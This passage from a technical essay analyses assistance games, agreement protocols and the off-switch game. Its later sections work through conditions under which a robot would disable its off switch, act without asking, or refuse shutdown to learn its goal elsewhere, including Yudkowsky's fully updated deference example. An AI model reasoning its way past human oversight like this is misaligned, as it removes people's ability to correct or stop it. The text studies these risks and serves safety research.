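The transcript is identical to the one an accurate human would produce if tea were worth 0.7 to her, so no test that uses only the transcript can distinguish the two cases. If the tolerance is 0.05, the agreement criterion has not been met, because the human's real expectation is 0.6 and the robot's is 0.7. The robot can't know this and treats the conversation as finished.

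Her bias is 80 times as large as the largest noise the protocol would add at this tolerance. The triangular errors also centre on zero, so they largely cancel over many messages, whereas a hundred reports from this human would still average 0.1 too high. Even if the protocol allowed much larger errors, it would still treat them as random.

Nayebi's referee would detect the human's bias, but only because the referee sees the true state. The human therefore fails the test for a total Bayesian wannabe, so the theorem does not apply to her. The robot can't run the same test because the true state is what it is trying to learn.

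A robot that allowed for bias would face a small version of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. If the human reports 0.7, her value could be 0.7 with no bias, or 0.6 with a bias of 0.1, and the robot can choose between these only by using its prior beliefs about bias. It could test for bias by asking about something whose value to her it already knows. If it knows that water is worth 0.6 to her and she reports 0.7, her bias for water is 0.1. Using this to correct her report on tea requires assuming that she overstates both drinks by the same amount.

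A constant bias often does no harm, since adding 0.1 to the value of every drink leaves their order unchanged. An uneven bias can change the order. If tea is worth 0.55 and she overstates only tea by 0.1, the robot will serve it instead of water and lose 0.05. More generally, if her reports are off by at most 0.1 and the robot adopts them, it can lose up to 0.2, by the same reasoning that gave the earlier limit of 2ε.

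Uneven biases are also more realistic. Armstrong and Mindermann describe an experiment on anchoring, the tendency for an irrelevant number to influence a judgement. The last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

### Nayebi's defence of the ideal case

Nayebi knows that people aren't Bayesians but studies them as if they were, partly because the ideal case serves as a benchmark. He argues that if agreement is hard for perfectly rational agents with noiseless messages, it can only be harder for real ones.

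This works well for his hardness results, which state how many bits any protocol must exchange in the worst case. A designer can't avoid such a limit by hoping that real people will be more efficient than ideal Bayesians. But the limits apply only to parties whose estimates take account of what each of them knows. Two people can beat the limits by ignoring all evidence and always answering 1/2, since they then agree without exchanging any messages.

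The benchmark argument doesn't apply to the proofs that agreement will be reached. These proofs rely on the agents' abilities at every step, so a failure of rationality can break the guarantee altogether. The human who overstates by 0.1 doesn't make the conversation longer or more complicated, but does make it end with the wrong answer.

Nayebi's second reason is that the human has a motive to cooperate. In his view, people fall short of Bayesian rationality largely because they cling to their beliefs and favor evidence that confirms them. Here the human doesn't need to change her mind, because the AI system is trying to match an objective she already prefers.

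For an assistance game, this is a good answer to the worry about stubbornness. A person who knows that she wants tea has no reason to revise that belief, so only the robot has to revise its beliefs about what she wants. But wanting to cooperate doesn't make her reports accurate. The people in the anchoring experiment had good reason to name a price that reflected what the goods were worth to them, and irrelevant digits still influenced the price.

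### Calibration in place of Bayes' rule

*Tractable Agreement Protocols*, by Collina, Goel, Gupta and Roth, drops the requirement that the parties be Bayesians. It instead requires both the human and the model to be calibrated, meaning that their predictions match the outcomes on average. If the human predicts a 70% chance that a parcel will arrive on time, it should do so on about 70% of the days she makes that prediction. She can be calibrated without having a prior or knowing what information the model has.

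Ordinary calibration is too weak for this purpose. If the parcel arrives on time on half of all days, someone who predicts 50% every morning is perfectly calibrated even though she ignores everything she hears. The conditions therefore have to take the conversation into account. Suppose the model predicts 90% on some days and 10% on the others, and both predictions are calibrated. On the 90% days, the parcel arrives on time nine times in ten but she still predicts 50%, so her predictions on those days are not calibrated. To fix this, she has to respond to the model's messages, but she doesn't need to know how the model produced them.

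One version of the protocol concerns which action to take. It groups the days by the pair of actions that the human and the model favour, and requires the human's predictions in each group to add up to roughly the same total as the outcomes. If she favours a different action from the model because she predicts that it will do much better, it does do better on average over those days. The model must meet the same condition when it replies. Every serious disagreement therefore improves the recommendations, and since they can only improve so much, serious disagreements can't continue indefinitely.

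Checking calibration also reveals a human who overstates by 0.1. On the days she says 0.7, the average outcome is 0.6, so anyone who keeps a record will find the difference.

In an assistance game, however, the robot may have no outcomes to record. It can see whether a parcel arrived, but not how much the human valued a cup of tea, and the definition of CIRL doesn't let its choices depend on the reward. It could ask her afterwards how good the tea was, but someone who overstates in advance may also overstate afterwards. Calibration is therefore a realistic replacement for Bayes' rule when the parties are predicting facts, but when they are estimating what something is worth to the human, it needs a measurement of that worth that doesn't come from her reports.

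### When the AI systems have other aims

Collina and colleagues, in their work on competition between AI systems, drop the shared aim assumed in CIRL and Nayebi's framework. Each system's goal is for the user to choose the action that suits its provider.

They assume instead that the providers' aims balance out, meaning that some weighted sum of the AI systems' utility functions, plus a constant, comes within ε of the user's own. In their example, a doctor consults medical systems sponsored by drug companies. Suppose there are two companies, and each system values treatments as the doctor does but adds 0.2 for its own company's drug. The average of the two systems' utilities is then the doctor's utility plus 0.1 for each drug. If these drugs are the only treatments, the 0.1 is a constant, so the condition holds exactly.

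If the doctor can also prescribe no drug, the average gives each drug a bonus of 0.1 over that option, and the best constant still leaves an error of 0.05. Adding competitors with different biases reduces the error, because with ten companies the average bonus for each drug is only 0.02. But adding competitors doesn't correct a bias that every system shares, such as favouring medication in general.

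Under this condition, Collina and colleagues show that the user can do about as well as she would with a single, perfectly aligned system, given further assumptions about her and what she can learn. In one version she chooses by quantal response, which has the same formula as the Boltzmann model with her expected values in place of Q. This user updates correctly and reports truthfully but makes mistakes when she acts, so she has one kind of rationality and not the other. They suggest that she might even commit to behaving this way, because it gives her a more robust guarantee.

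Another version makes no assumption about how information is divided between the human and the AI systems. She evaluates every system in advance and then uses only the one that gives her the highest expected utility, so a provider can influence her only if she chooses its system.

They also tested whether the balancing condition is plausible. In one experiment, a language model with a handwritten prompt stood in for the human and judged 1,000 ethical scenarios. Up to 100 rephrased versions of the prompt stood in for imperfectly aligned AI systems. The best weighted combination of these systems matched the "human" judgements substantially better than any single system. The same was true for average film ratings and for real people's answers to opinion surveys.

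These experiments measure how well the systems' aims can be combined to match a person's judgements, and they take those judgements as given. If a doctor overrates one of the drugs in her answers, the combination that best matches her answers will overrate it too.

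## What the communication bounds say about assistance games

Translating CIRL into an agreement problem is meant to measure how much the human and the robot have to communicate, which the definition of CIRL leaves out. Nayebi proves several limits on the number of bits or messages and on computing time. The players can also lose reward while the robot is still learning, and his limits don't count that loss. A game can do well on one of these three measures and very badly on another.

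### The minimum number of bits

The most general result is a lower bound. There are objectives, state spaces and priors for which any protocol must exchange at least

Ω(MN² log(1/ε)) bits.

The symbol Ω means "at least in proportion to" and omits a constant factor. M is the number of objectives, N² is roughly proportional to the number of pairs of agents, and log(1/ε) measures precision. Tightening the tolerance ε from 0.1 to 0.01 doubles log(1/ε). With one human, one robot and one objective, M and N² are fixed, so the bound varies only with log(1/ε).

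In an assistance game, the robot needs more bits from the human to estimate the human's values more precisely. Suppose tea is worth one of ten evenly spaced values to the human, from 0 to 1, and the robot must estimate that value to within 0.05. Neighbouring values are 1/9 apart, so no estimate is within 0.05 of two of them. To be right in all ten cases, the robot needs ten distinguishable messages, which take four bits.

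Nayebi's main conclusion is that encoding "all human values" is intractable and that designers should settle on a short list of objectives. His reason is that the number of bits communicated grows in proportion to M, the number of objectives.

This argument is convincing when the objectives are unrelated, and in his framework each task does have its own state space. In an assistance game, however, every objective depends on the same θ. The repaired translation of the office-supplies game has three objectives and eight values of θ. Three bits are enough to specify θ, which determines all three objectives exactly. If the robot could make a hundred more kinds of batch, M would rise to 103, but three bits would still be enough, because the number of bits depends on how much people's tastes vary.

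A second lower bound covers "smooth" protocols, which don't leave the agents' beliefs further apart than their priors were. It adds a term for the distance ν between the priors:

Ω(MN²(ν + log(1/ε))) bits.

For agents with one prior each, ν is the sum, over all states, of the absolute differences between their prior probabilities. The theorem assumes ν is at most 1. If ε is 1/2 or less, log₂(1/ε) is at least 1, so the new term can at most double the sum, which doesn't change an Ω bound. In CIRL, both players start from P₀, so ν is zero.

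### Reaching a common prior, then agreeing

Nayebi's upper bound guarantees that agents will agree after at most

O(MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²)) messages,

where O means "at most in proportion to" and D is the number of states. For one human, one robot and one objective, this reduces to O(D + 1/(ε²δ²)). The two terms come from two stages of the proof.

In the first stage, the agents exchange expectations until their beliefs fit a common prior. Nayebi arranges the messages so that news from any agent reaches all the others within a number of messages proportional to N. If the agents still disagree after that many messages, at least one of them must have received a surprising message and split a group in its partition. A partition of D states can be split at most D − 1 times, so N agents can make at most N(D − 1) splits. Each split takes on the order of N messages, so the total is on the order of N²D.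 In the worst case, every agent ends up knowing the exact state. As the flask example showed, the argument fails if agents disagree but can predict each other's messages.

In the second stage, the agents adopt the common prior and follow Aaronson's protocol for many agents, which takes about N³/(δε)² messages if they can pass messages only around a ring. For all pairs to agree at once, each pair's probability of failure has to be N² times smaller. Because δ is squared, this multiplies the number of messages by N⁴, which raises the N³ to N⁷. Dividing the permitted failure probability among M objectives adds a factor of M², and repeating the procedure for every objective adds another factor of M.

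In CIRL, the first stage is unnecessary because the players already share P₀. The second stage is also much shorter than the formula would predict. With ε = δ = 0.1, the formula gives 10,000 messages, ignoring constant factors. Aaronson's limit for two agents with a common prior is 1,000, and a human who knows θ needs to send only one exact report per objective.

We therefore learn little about CIRL as defined from the D term. If θ has a million possible values, the first stage could take on the order of a million messages, but naming the true value takes only 20 bits. Even if the robot also has private information, each player can name the group of states that they know contains the true one. This takes each player at most log₂ D bits, rounded up, so with a million states they need at most 40 bits in total. They then have the same information, and if they have a common prior, they make the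 same estimate.

The number of states matters more if the human can't say what she likes. Suppose a menu has sixteen drinks, the human wants exactly one of them, and she can only accept or refuse what the robot offers. In the worst case, she refuses fifteen drinks before the robot knows what she wants. If the robot can ask which half of the menu her drink is in, four questions are enough. The worst-case number of offers grows in proportion to the number of possible tastes, while the number of questions grows in proportion to its logarithm.

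### Messages that shift beliefs gradually

A third lower bound does include D. It is

Ω(MN²[Dν + log(1/ε)]) bits,

and it covers protocols in which each bit can change the relative likelihood of any two states by at most a constant factor. Nayebi considers this realistic because agents usually update their beliefs incrementally. It also applies only to protocols that reach agreement by first establishing a common prior in a particular way, which Hellman and Samet described.

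Suppose the factor is 3 and the human wants tea. She sends one-bit messages, choosing "tea" three times in four and "coffee" the rest of the time, and would do the reverse if she wanted coffee. Each "tea" triples the robot's odds that she wants tea, and each "coffee" divides them by three. Starting from even odds, the robot needs three more "tea" messages than "coffee" messages to bring its expectation for tea within 0.05 of the true value, which takes six messages on average.

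One exact report would have been enough, but the condition rules it out. The human would never report that tea is worth 1 if she wanted coffee, so the report changes the relative likelihood of the two states by an infinite factor. So does any message that eliminates a state the listener considered possible, such as Alice's first report about the parcel. The condition better describes learning from noisy behaviour. For a Boltzmann human with β = 0.5, an order for tea multiplies the odds that she wants tea by 7.4, and no single order makes either taste certain.

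The Dν term is harder to interpret because the theorem's premises already guarantee a common prior. The theorem requires the starting partitions to be connected and tight. Connected means that a chain of states links any two states, with each state sharing a group with the next in some agent's partition. Tight means that removing any link would break the connection.

The smallest interesting example has three states. Alice can't tell state 1 from state 2, and Bob can't tell state 2 from state 3. If Alice considers state 1 three times as likely as state 2, and Bob considers states 2 and 3 equally likely, then a prior of 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5 fits both of their beliefs. They would have a common prior whatever the ratios were.

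The same holds for any number of states. Connected and tight partitions have D − 1 links, the number of ratios that Hellman and Samet's condition requires, so a common prior exists before anyone speaks.

Nayebi says that ν is zero exactly when a common prior exists, but his formula allows each agent either a single prior or a set of priors. If an agent's set contains every prior that fits its beliefs within its groups, the premises imply that ν is zero, but the theorem requires ν to be positive.

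If each agent has a single prior, ν can be positive even when one common prior would give both agents the right beliefs after each has seen their own information. Suppose Alice's probabilities for the three states are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6, and Bob's are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Then ν = 1, but the prior of 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5 works for both of them. Under this reading, the Dν term can't be the communication needed to create a common prior. At most, it is the communication needed to find that prior, or to bring the agents' original priors together, through gradual messages, and CIRL needs no communication for either purpose.

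### What limited computing power adds

For agents who estimate by sampling instead of calculating exactly, Nayebi's limit on computing time is exponential in D for the first stage and in 1/(δε)² for the second. In his example, two agents share a prior and discuss one objective, with ε = δ = 1/2. To make their conversation hard to distinguish from one between ideal Bayesians, his formula gives about 10 to the power 10^13.28 evaluations and samples, a number with about 19 trillion digits.

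The bound is an upper limit for one method, and agents may need far less. With a tolerance of 1/2, a robot that expects a reward of 1/2 already agrees with every possible human, because every value between 0 and 1 is within 1/2 of its estimate. Most of the computation in the example goes into imitating ideal Bayesians, and the robot could serve the right drink without imitating them.

Nayebi also proves a lower bound for the sampling method, and this bound is more informative about safety. Suppose two agents' priors differ only in the probability of one rare state. If the priors are a distance ν apart, the agents may need about 1/ν samples to find the difference. With D states, ν can be as small as e^(−D), so the number of samples can grow exponentially with D. He concludes that reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its objective without doing what people intended, is unavoidable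 across a large state space.

Rare states can cause problems in an assistance game even when the person and the robot have the same prior. Suppose one person in 10,000 is allergic to tea, and a robot represents the possible values of θ by 1,000 random draws from P₀. There is about a 90% chance that none of the draws includes the allergy, in which case the robot treats the allergy as impossible and can't interpret a person's report of it.

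More samples would help, but a designer who knows about the allergy can add it to the robot's list and have the robot ask about it, which takes one bit. This fits Nayebi's recommendation to concentrate oversight on the parts of the state space that matter most for safety.

### An assistance game with 10^400 goals

These bounds all concern the worst case. An upper bound has to hold for every objective and prior, and a lower bound shows only that some problems need at least that much communication. Neither is an estimate of how much communication an ordinary task needs, because ordinary tasks have structure that the worst cases may lack.

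*AssistanceZero* (2025), by Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, introduces an assistance game set in Minecraft. The human wants to build a particular house, and the assistant has to infer which one from her actions. The game has on the order of 10^400 possible goals, whereas earlier work on assistance games had mostly considered a handful of possible reward functions.

The building site is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 = 1,100 locations, each of which can hold one of ten block types, including air. There are 10^1100 ways to fill it, and specifying one takes about 3,650 bits. Specifying one of 10^400 goals takes about 1,330 bits, or 166 typed characters at 8 bits each. The average could be lower if more common houses get shorter codes.

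The agreement bounds give very different figures for the same game. With one state for each goal, the D term allows for about 10^400 messages, far more than the number of atoms in the universe, which Nayebi cites an estimate of about 4.8 × 10^79 for. The repaired translation gives a smaller figure but is still wasteful. It gives each of the game's more than 20,000 possible actions its own objective. Using four bits for each would take over 80,000 bits for a single decision, about 60 times the number needed to specify the whole house.

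The assistant can also be useful before it knows the whole plan. Because the houses have structure, it can infer something about the goal from what the human builds. For instance, if walls are usually made of one material, the assistant can infer from a few stone blocks that the rest of the wall is probably stone. It can then add to the wall while it is still uncertain about the roof.

The difficulty in this game is computational. No assistant can keep a separate probability for each of 10^400 houses, and planning ahead takes a lot of computation when there are over 20,000 actions to consider at every step. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) write that the algorithms of Malik and colleagues and of *AssistanceZero* did well in experiments, but that neither comes with a proof that it learns to play optimally.

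### Reward lost while learning

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study the third cost directly, in a version of the assistance game that repeats for T rounds. In each round, the human sees her current preference θ, which may change between rounds, and chooses an action. The assistant sees her action but not θ, and responds. Both then receive the same reward, between 0 and 1, and the assistant sees the reward.

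They measure performance by assistance regret, which compares the players' total reward with what they would have earned by using the best fixed pair of policies from the start, chosen with knowledge of every preference that came up. Their guarantee uses a lower benchmark of 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of that best total. They prove that the total shortfall below this benchmark over T rounds grows at most in proportion to T^(3/4), apart from logarithmic factors, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero.

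To see where the 63% comes from, suppose the human can press one of two unlabelled buttons and the assistant can serve tea, coffee or water, with the same rewards as before. The assistant's policy assigns one drink to each button, so it is in effect a menu with two items, from which she chooses the one she likes better. If she is equally likely to want tea or coffee in each round, the menus have these average values:

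| Menu | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Water only | 0.6 |
| Tea only | 0.5 |
| Water and tea | 0.8 |
| Tea and coffee | 1 |

Adding an item to a menu never helps more after other items have been added. For example, coffee adds 0.5 to an empty menu but only 0.2 to one that already has water. Functions with this property are called submodular, and efficient algorithms can find good, though not always optimal, solutions for them.

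A planner who adds the best item one at a time would choose water first, then tea or coffee, and get 0.8 instead of 1. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use a more sophisticated method, but they prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 63% of the best possible value in every game unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists consider very unlikely. A planner can compare all nine assignments of drinks to buttons in this small game, but that becomes impractical in larger games because the number of policy pairs grows exponentially with the number of preferences and human actions.

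The players also have to coordinate without a planner who directs them both. Suppose the human presses the left button for tea and the right one for coffee, but the assistant interprets left as coffee and right as tea. If both notice the mismatch and switch, they are still mismatched, and they could go on switching forever without earning any reward. If only the assistant switches, they match after one bad round.

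Ananthakrishnan and colleagues therefore have the human change her policy rarely, while the assistant adapts quickly. She works out a good pair of policies from her past preferences and plays her half, whatever the assistant has been doing. The assistant keeps a separate learning program for each of her actions, which finds the response that earns the most by trial and error, without estimating θ. If she changes policy p times over T rounds, the reward the assistant loses by having to adapt grows with √(Tp). She changes policy about √T times, which gives the T^(3/4) in the guarantee.

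The loss grows only as √T if the players agree beforehand on a code in which a sequence of human actions specifies a new policy for the assistant. In the button game, four presses are enough to specify any of the nine policies. Communicating these few bits reduces the loss of reward in this case because the assistant doesn't have to rediscover the policy by trial and error.

The guarantees become useful only after many rounds. If we apply the formulas to the button game with natural logarithms and no hidden constants, the average shortfall drops below 0.1 after about 8 trillion rounds, or about 400 million with the code. Even then, the guaranteed average is about 0.53, less than the 0.6 the assistant could earn by ignoring the buttons and always serving water. Like Nayebi's upper bounds, these formulas cover the hardest games of a given size, and the algorithms may learn much faster in easier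 ones.

The setting also differs from CIRL in ways that limit how far its results apply there. The assistant learns from rewards, which a CIRL robot can't use. The human follows a prescribed algorithm, and the sequence of her preferences is fixed before play begins. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that learning is fundamentally limited if her preferences can depend on what happened in earlier rounds. They leave open the cases where the assistant has its own private information, or where the players interact for a long time under one fixed preference, as they do in CIRL.

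## Reward uncertainty and the incentive to defer

In the communication and regret bounds, the robot's uncertainty about θ is a source of loss that the players should remove as fast as they can. But uncertainty can also make a robot safer, because a robot that isn't sure what the human wants has a reason to let her stop it. It may lose that reason once it has nothing left to learn from her.

### The off-switch game

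Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study this reason in a very small assistance game. The robot is considering an action that is worth U to the human. She knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and has three options:

- It can act without consulting her, which yields U. Disabling its off switch is one way to do this.
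- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can defer, which means announcing the action and waiting while she either allows it or switches the robot off.

Both players receive the same payoff. A rational human allows the action if U is positive and presses the switch if U is negative, so deferring yields U or 0, whichever is larger. A robot that decides alone has to choose before it knows U, and the most it can expect is the larger of E[U] and 0. The incentive to defer is the difference:

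Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting yields 6 − 4 = 2 on average, switching off yields 0, and deferring yields 0.6 × 10 = 6. Without deferring, the robot does best by acting, so Δ = 6 − 2 = 4.

With a rational human, Δ is never negative. Deferring rather than acting avoids the losses when U is negative, worth 4 here. Deferring rather than switching off captures the gains when U is positive, worth 6. Δ is the smaller of these two amounts, and it is zero only if the robot already knows that U isn't negative, or that it isn't positive. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues liken this to a standard result in decision theory, that free information never makes a decision-maker worse off on average.

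The result depends on the human's choice carrying information about U. If lightning disabled the robot four times in ten regardless of U, waiting would yield 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, so the robot would do better to act at once.

More uncertainty generally gives the robot more reason to defer. If its belief about U is normal with mean 2 and standard deviation 10, Δ is about 3.1. With the same mean and a standard deviation of 1, Δ is less than 0.01, because the robot is almost sure the action is good.

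### When the human makes mistakes

Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability p, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring then yields

0.6 × (1 − p) × 10 − 0.4 × p × 10 = 6 − 10p.

Deferring is worth more than the 2 from acting only if p, the probability that the human is wrong, is below 0.4. The threshold is 0.4 because the robot's own best guess, that the action is good, is wrong 40% of the time.

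Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead use the two-option version of the Boltzmann model. For a normally distributed belief with mean μ and variance σ², they derive

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C).

Here π(U) is the probability that she allows an action worth U, and π′ is the rate at which that probability rises with U. C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because her choices respond to the action's worth. The second is what it would lose on average if she overruled it at random.

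Their example of a human who shouldn't get the final say is a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car. There is little uncertainty about the car's goal, which is to drive there safely, and the toddler has little idea when to press the off switch. At the extreme, a robot that is certain of U can defer without loss only to someone who never errs, and even then it gains nothing by deferring.

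### What the agreement criterion leaves out

In Remark 2 of the 2025 paper, Nayebi argues that the agreement framework also covers the off-switch game, because the game is a special case of CIRL and the agents "encode their uncertainty of the reward" by communicating what they expect it to be.

A robot's expected value for an action doesn't show how uncertain the robot is. The robot in the example expects the action to be worth 2, and its Δ is 4. A robot that is certain the action is worth 2 reports the same value, but its Δ is 0. The human can tell these robots apart only because the framework assumes she knows the robot's partition and prior.

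A more basic difficulty is that the agreement criterion can't express the result that a robot has an incentive to defer. The deference theorem compares the robot's payoffs from three options, but the criterion contains no payoffs or options and requires only that two expectations be close. A robot that waits for permission and a robot that has cut the wires to its off switch can hold the same beliefs and send the same messages, in which case both meet the criterion or both fail it.

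The two models also differ in who makes the decision. In the off-switch game, a robot that defers learns what the human thinks of the action and lets her decide whether to allow it. In an agreement protocol, the robot gets her information but still makes the decision itself.

### Adding a decision after the conversation

The theorem applies again if the human and the robot talk until they meet the agreement criterion, and the robot then chooses between acting, switching off and deferring. As before, only the human has private information, and the probabilities come from the robot's prior.

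Utilities have to lie between 0 and 1. In the example they run from −10 to 10, so switching off becomes 1/2, the action becomes 1 or 0, and the original Δ of 4 becomes 4/20 = 0.2. Write f for the true worth of the action on this scale, c for the worth of switching off, and q for the robot's expectation of f after the conversation. Then

Δ = E[max(f, c)] − max(q, c),

where the expectation covers whatever the robot still considers possible. If f and q differ by some amount, the larger of f and c can exceed the larger of q and c by no more than that amount. Since the human knows f, agreement means that f and q differ by at most ε, except with probability δ, when they may differ by as much as 1. Averaged over all the ways the conversation could go,

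Δ ≤ ε + δ.

With ε = δ = 0.05, the incentive to defer falls from 0.2 of the range to at most 0.1, and under exact agreement it falls to 0. A tighter limit of (ε + δ)/2 also holds, because only errors in one direction contribute to Δ. Since q is the robot's average estimate, its overestimates and underestimates balance, so those errors make up half of the total.

The table shows what happens in the example, on the original scale, as the robot becomes surer that the action is good.

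| Robot's probability that the action is good | Acting | Deferring to a human who never errs | Deferring to a human who errs one time in ten | Error rate above which the robot stops deferring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 40% |
| 0.8 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 20% |
| 0.96 | 9.2 | 9.6 | 8.6 | 4% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 0% |

A conversation that leaves the robot 96% sure that an action is good, or 96% sure that it is bad, satisfies the criterion with ε = δ = 0.05. Before the conversation, the robot would have deferred to a person who errs one time in ten. Afterwards, it acts without her if the action looks good and switches itself off if the action looks bad. The robot now gains less from deferring to her, even though her judgement is as reliable as before.

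In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove a similar result for a game with the same order of play. The human first sends the robot a list of her preferences between pairs of options, such as risotto recipes with different amounts of butter. The robot estimates her utility function from the list and then acts, does nothing or defers. If she is rational, deferring is always among its best options. If she sometimes errs and the robot has no uncertainty left, deferring is never best.

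Asking for permission takes one more message, so if each message reduces the payoff, a robot with no uncertainty bypasses even a perfectly rational human. In the example, if asking reduces the payoff by 0.1, a robot that knows the action is good gets 9.9 from deferring and 10 from acting.

Benavoli and colleagues simulated 1,000 games, each with 30 noisy preferences. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of the human's utility never deferred, while robots that also tracked their uncertainty sometimes did. The researchers recommend building systems that represent uncertainty. This prevents a robot from becoming sure too soon, but its uncertainty still shrinks as the human answers more questions, which is the whole purpose of talking in an agreement protocol.

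### Fully updated deference

Critics had raised the same objection to CIRL itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls it the problem of fully updated deference. An AI system that defers because humans know more about its goal would do even better by learning what they know and then pursuing the goal without them.

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the argument with a machine that thinks humans want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When it starts making blue paperclips, its programmer shouts and lunges for the off switch. The machine concludes that blue paperclips were wrong, which leaves two theories. If it picks one, it has an even chance of being right, so it should let humans switch it off if they would achieve more than half of the possible value on their own. But it could also refuse to shut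 down, find out which theory is right, and achieve all of the possible value.

The off-switch game leaves out the option of disabling the switch, learning U from another source, and then deciding whether to act. Suppose learning U this way reduces the robot's utility by k. The robot then acts if U is 10 and switches itself off if U is −10, so its expected utility is 6 − k. Deferring yields 6 − 10p, where p is the probability that the human errs, so the robot defers only if k is more than 10p. If the human errs one time in ten, the robot will disable the switch whenever k is less than 1, even though it is still quite unsure about U when it does so. The objection therefore applies before the robot has learned anything, because a robot that expects to be well informed later has a reason to resist being switched off now.

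In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model, the robot learns about the objective only from whether the human presses the switch, which they acknowledge is an important limitation. *The Veto Variable* (2026) counts the absence of other sources of information as a third condition for deference, along with well-calibrated uncertainty in the robot and sufficiently rational interventions by the human.

An agreement protocol breaks this third condition by design. It gives the robot a stream of reports about the objective that doesn't pass through the off switch, so the robot can keep receiving them after it disables the switch. Nayebi's framework can therefore undermine the incentive to defer, which it also has no terms to describe. If a designer used it to train a CIRL robot before deployment, the training would remove the uncertainty that made the robot deferential.

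### A robot that is right

One reply is that the human would not need an off switch if the robot had learned her utility function exactly, because it would always do what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues discuss this idea in a footnote.

In the example, when the human errs one time in ten, the uninformed robot defers and the average payoff is 5. After a conversation that gives it exact information, the robot acts when the action is good and switches itself off when it is bad, which raises the average payoff to 6. The human is better off by 1, although she no longer controls the switch. Reporting honestly is also in her interest, because the robot uses whatever she tells it to raise her payoff. Benavoli and colleagues prove this for a human whose errors aren't random.

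According to a qualification in the footnote, even a robot that knows her utility function may lack some fact about the world that she has, and so may choose something she knows to be disastrous. In the one-sided case, an exact report on the action also covers such facts, because it states what the action is worth given everything she knows.

The reply depends on the robot being right. Δ measures the value of oversight under the robot's beliefs, and the bound of ε + δ also uses those beliefs. Suppose the action is good with probability 0.6, as before, but a faulty prior makes the robot 99% sure that it is good. The robot expects 9.8 from acting and 8.9 from deferring to someone who errs one time in ten, so it acts. At the true probability, acting yields 2 on average and deferring would yield 5. Judged by its own prior, the robot met the agreement criterion with ε = δ = 0.05 before anyone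 spoke.

### A prior broad enough to stay uncertain

Stuart Russell, a co-author of the CIRL and off-switch papers, answered Yudkowsky in the 2022 exchange. He expects the robot to begin with a weak prior that favours no utility function strongly, and to converge gradually. Until it converges, it would act cautiously, ask permission and observe. In his view, Yudkowsky's objection describes a robot that is completely certain of something false, which could happen only if its designer had given the truth a prior probability of zero.

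Even a little doubt can allow a robot to learn from human correction. Suppose the robot is 99.9% sure that a type of action is good, and it assumes that the human errs one time in ten, independently each time. She is then nine times as likely to press the off switch when the action is bad as when it is good. After four presses, the odds that the action is bad are 9⁴ to 999, or about 6.6 to 1, so the robot now believes it is probably bad. If the robot's prior had given "bad" a probability of zero, it would have attributed every press to human error, however many there were.

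However, she can press the switch only if the robot lets her. When it is 99.9% confident, it defers only to someone who errs less than one time in a thousand. If it maximises its expected payoff on a single action, it acts without asking, and she never makes the four presses that would have corrected it. In a longer game, the robot might defer the first few times to learn for later decisions, but only if it expects to gain more from what it learns than it loses by deferring.

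Yudkowsky's answer to Russell concerns the end of this process. A robot stops exploring when it no longer expects to find evidence that would resolve its remaining uncertainty, which can happen long before it is certain. Suppose the robot's probability that the action is good stays at 0.6, and the human's choices are no better than a coin toss. Deferring yields 6 − 5 = 1 and acting yields 2, so the robot acts despite believing there is a 40% chance of disaster. A broad prior keeps the robot uncertain, but that uncertainty gives it an incentive to defer only while the human can still resolve it.

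A robot may remain uncertain about a human's reward after watching her act, even if she makes no mistakes. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes an "inference ceiling" for robots that watch a person who acts as if she were alone. Suppose one action is her only best choice if her goal is A, but ties with another action if her goal is B. If the robot starts with even odds and sees her take the first action, its probability for A can rise no higher than 2/3, however rational it assumes she is.

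Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making a robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants increases its incentive to defer but makes it less useful. In their simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced that value more when the robot had more actions to choose from. They conclude that an overconfident robot will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective. In the table, if the evidence supports 96% but the designer holds the robot at 60%, it keeps deferring to the human who errs one time in ten and achieves a value of 8.6 when it could have achieved 9.2.

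Russell also argued that keeping watch is an action, so the robot would announce its plan to watch and let the human stop it, unless it was certain of her answer. He sees no problem with watching if it is guaranteed to be harmless. But his argument applies the off-switch theorem a second time, so it depends on the same conditions. A robot that thinks she might wrongly forbid it to watch has the same reason to bypass her as before.

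Russell's last reply is that small errors are tolerable. If the prior excludes the human's true utility function but includes one that would give her 99.9% of what she could have had when maximised, she is still probably much better off than she would be without help. This is true, and the earlier limit of 2ε on the robot's loss has the same form. But Russell measures the error by how much value the human loses. A utility function can be nearly right as code, or nearly right about ordinary actions, and still be badly wrong about the action the robot chooses. Yudkowsky expects any rule that people currently know how to write down to end up far from human values in this way. He adds that even a rule that worked would only remove the need to stop the machine, without ensuring that people could stop it.

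*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* argues that Yudkowsky is right if the AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that people can no longer correct, and that Russell is right otherwise.

### A sign error

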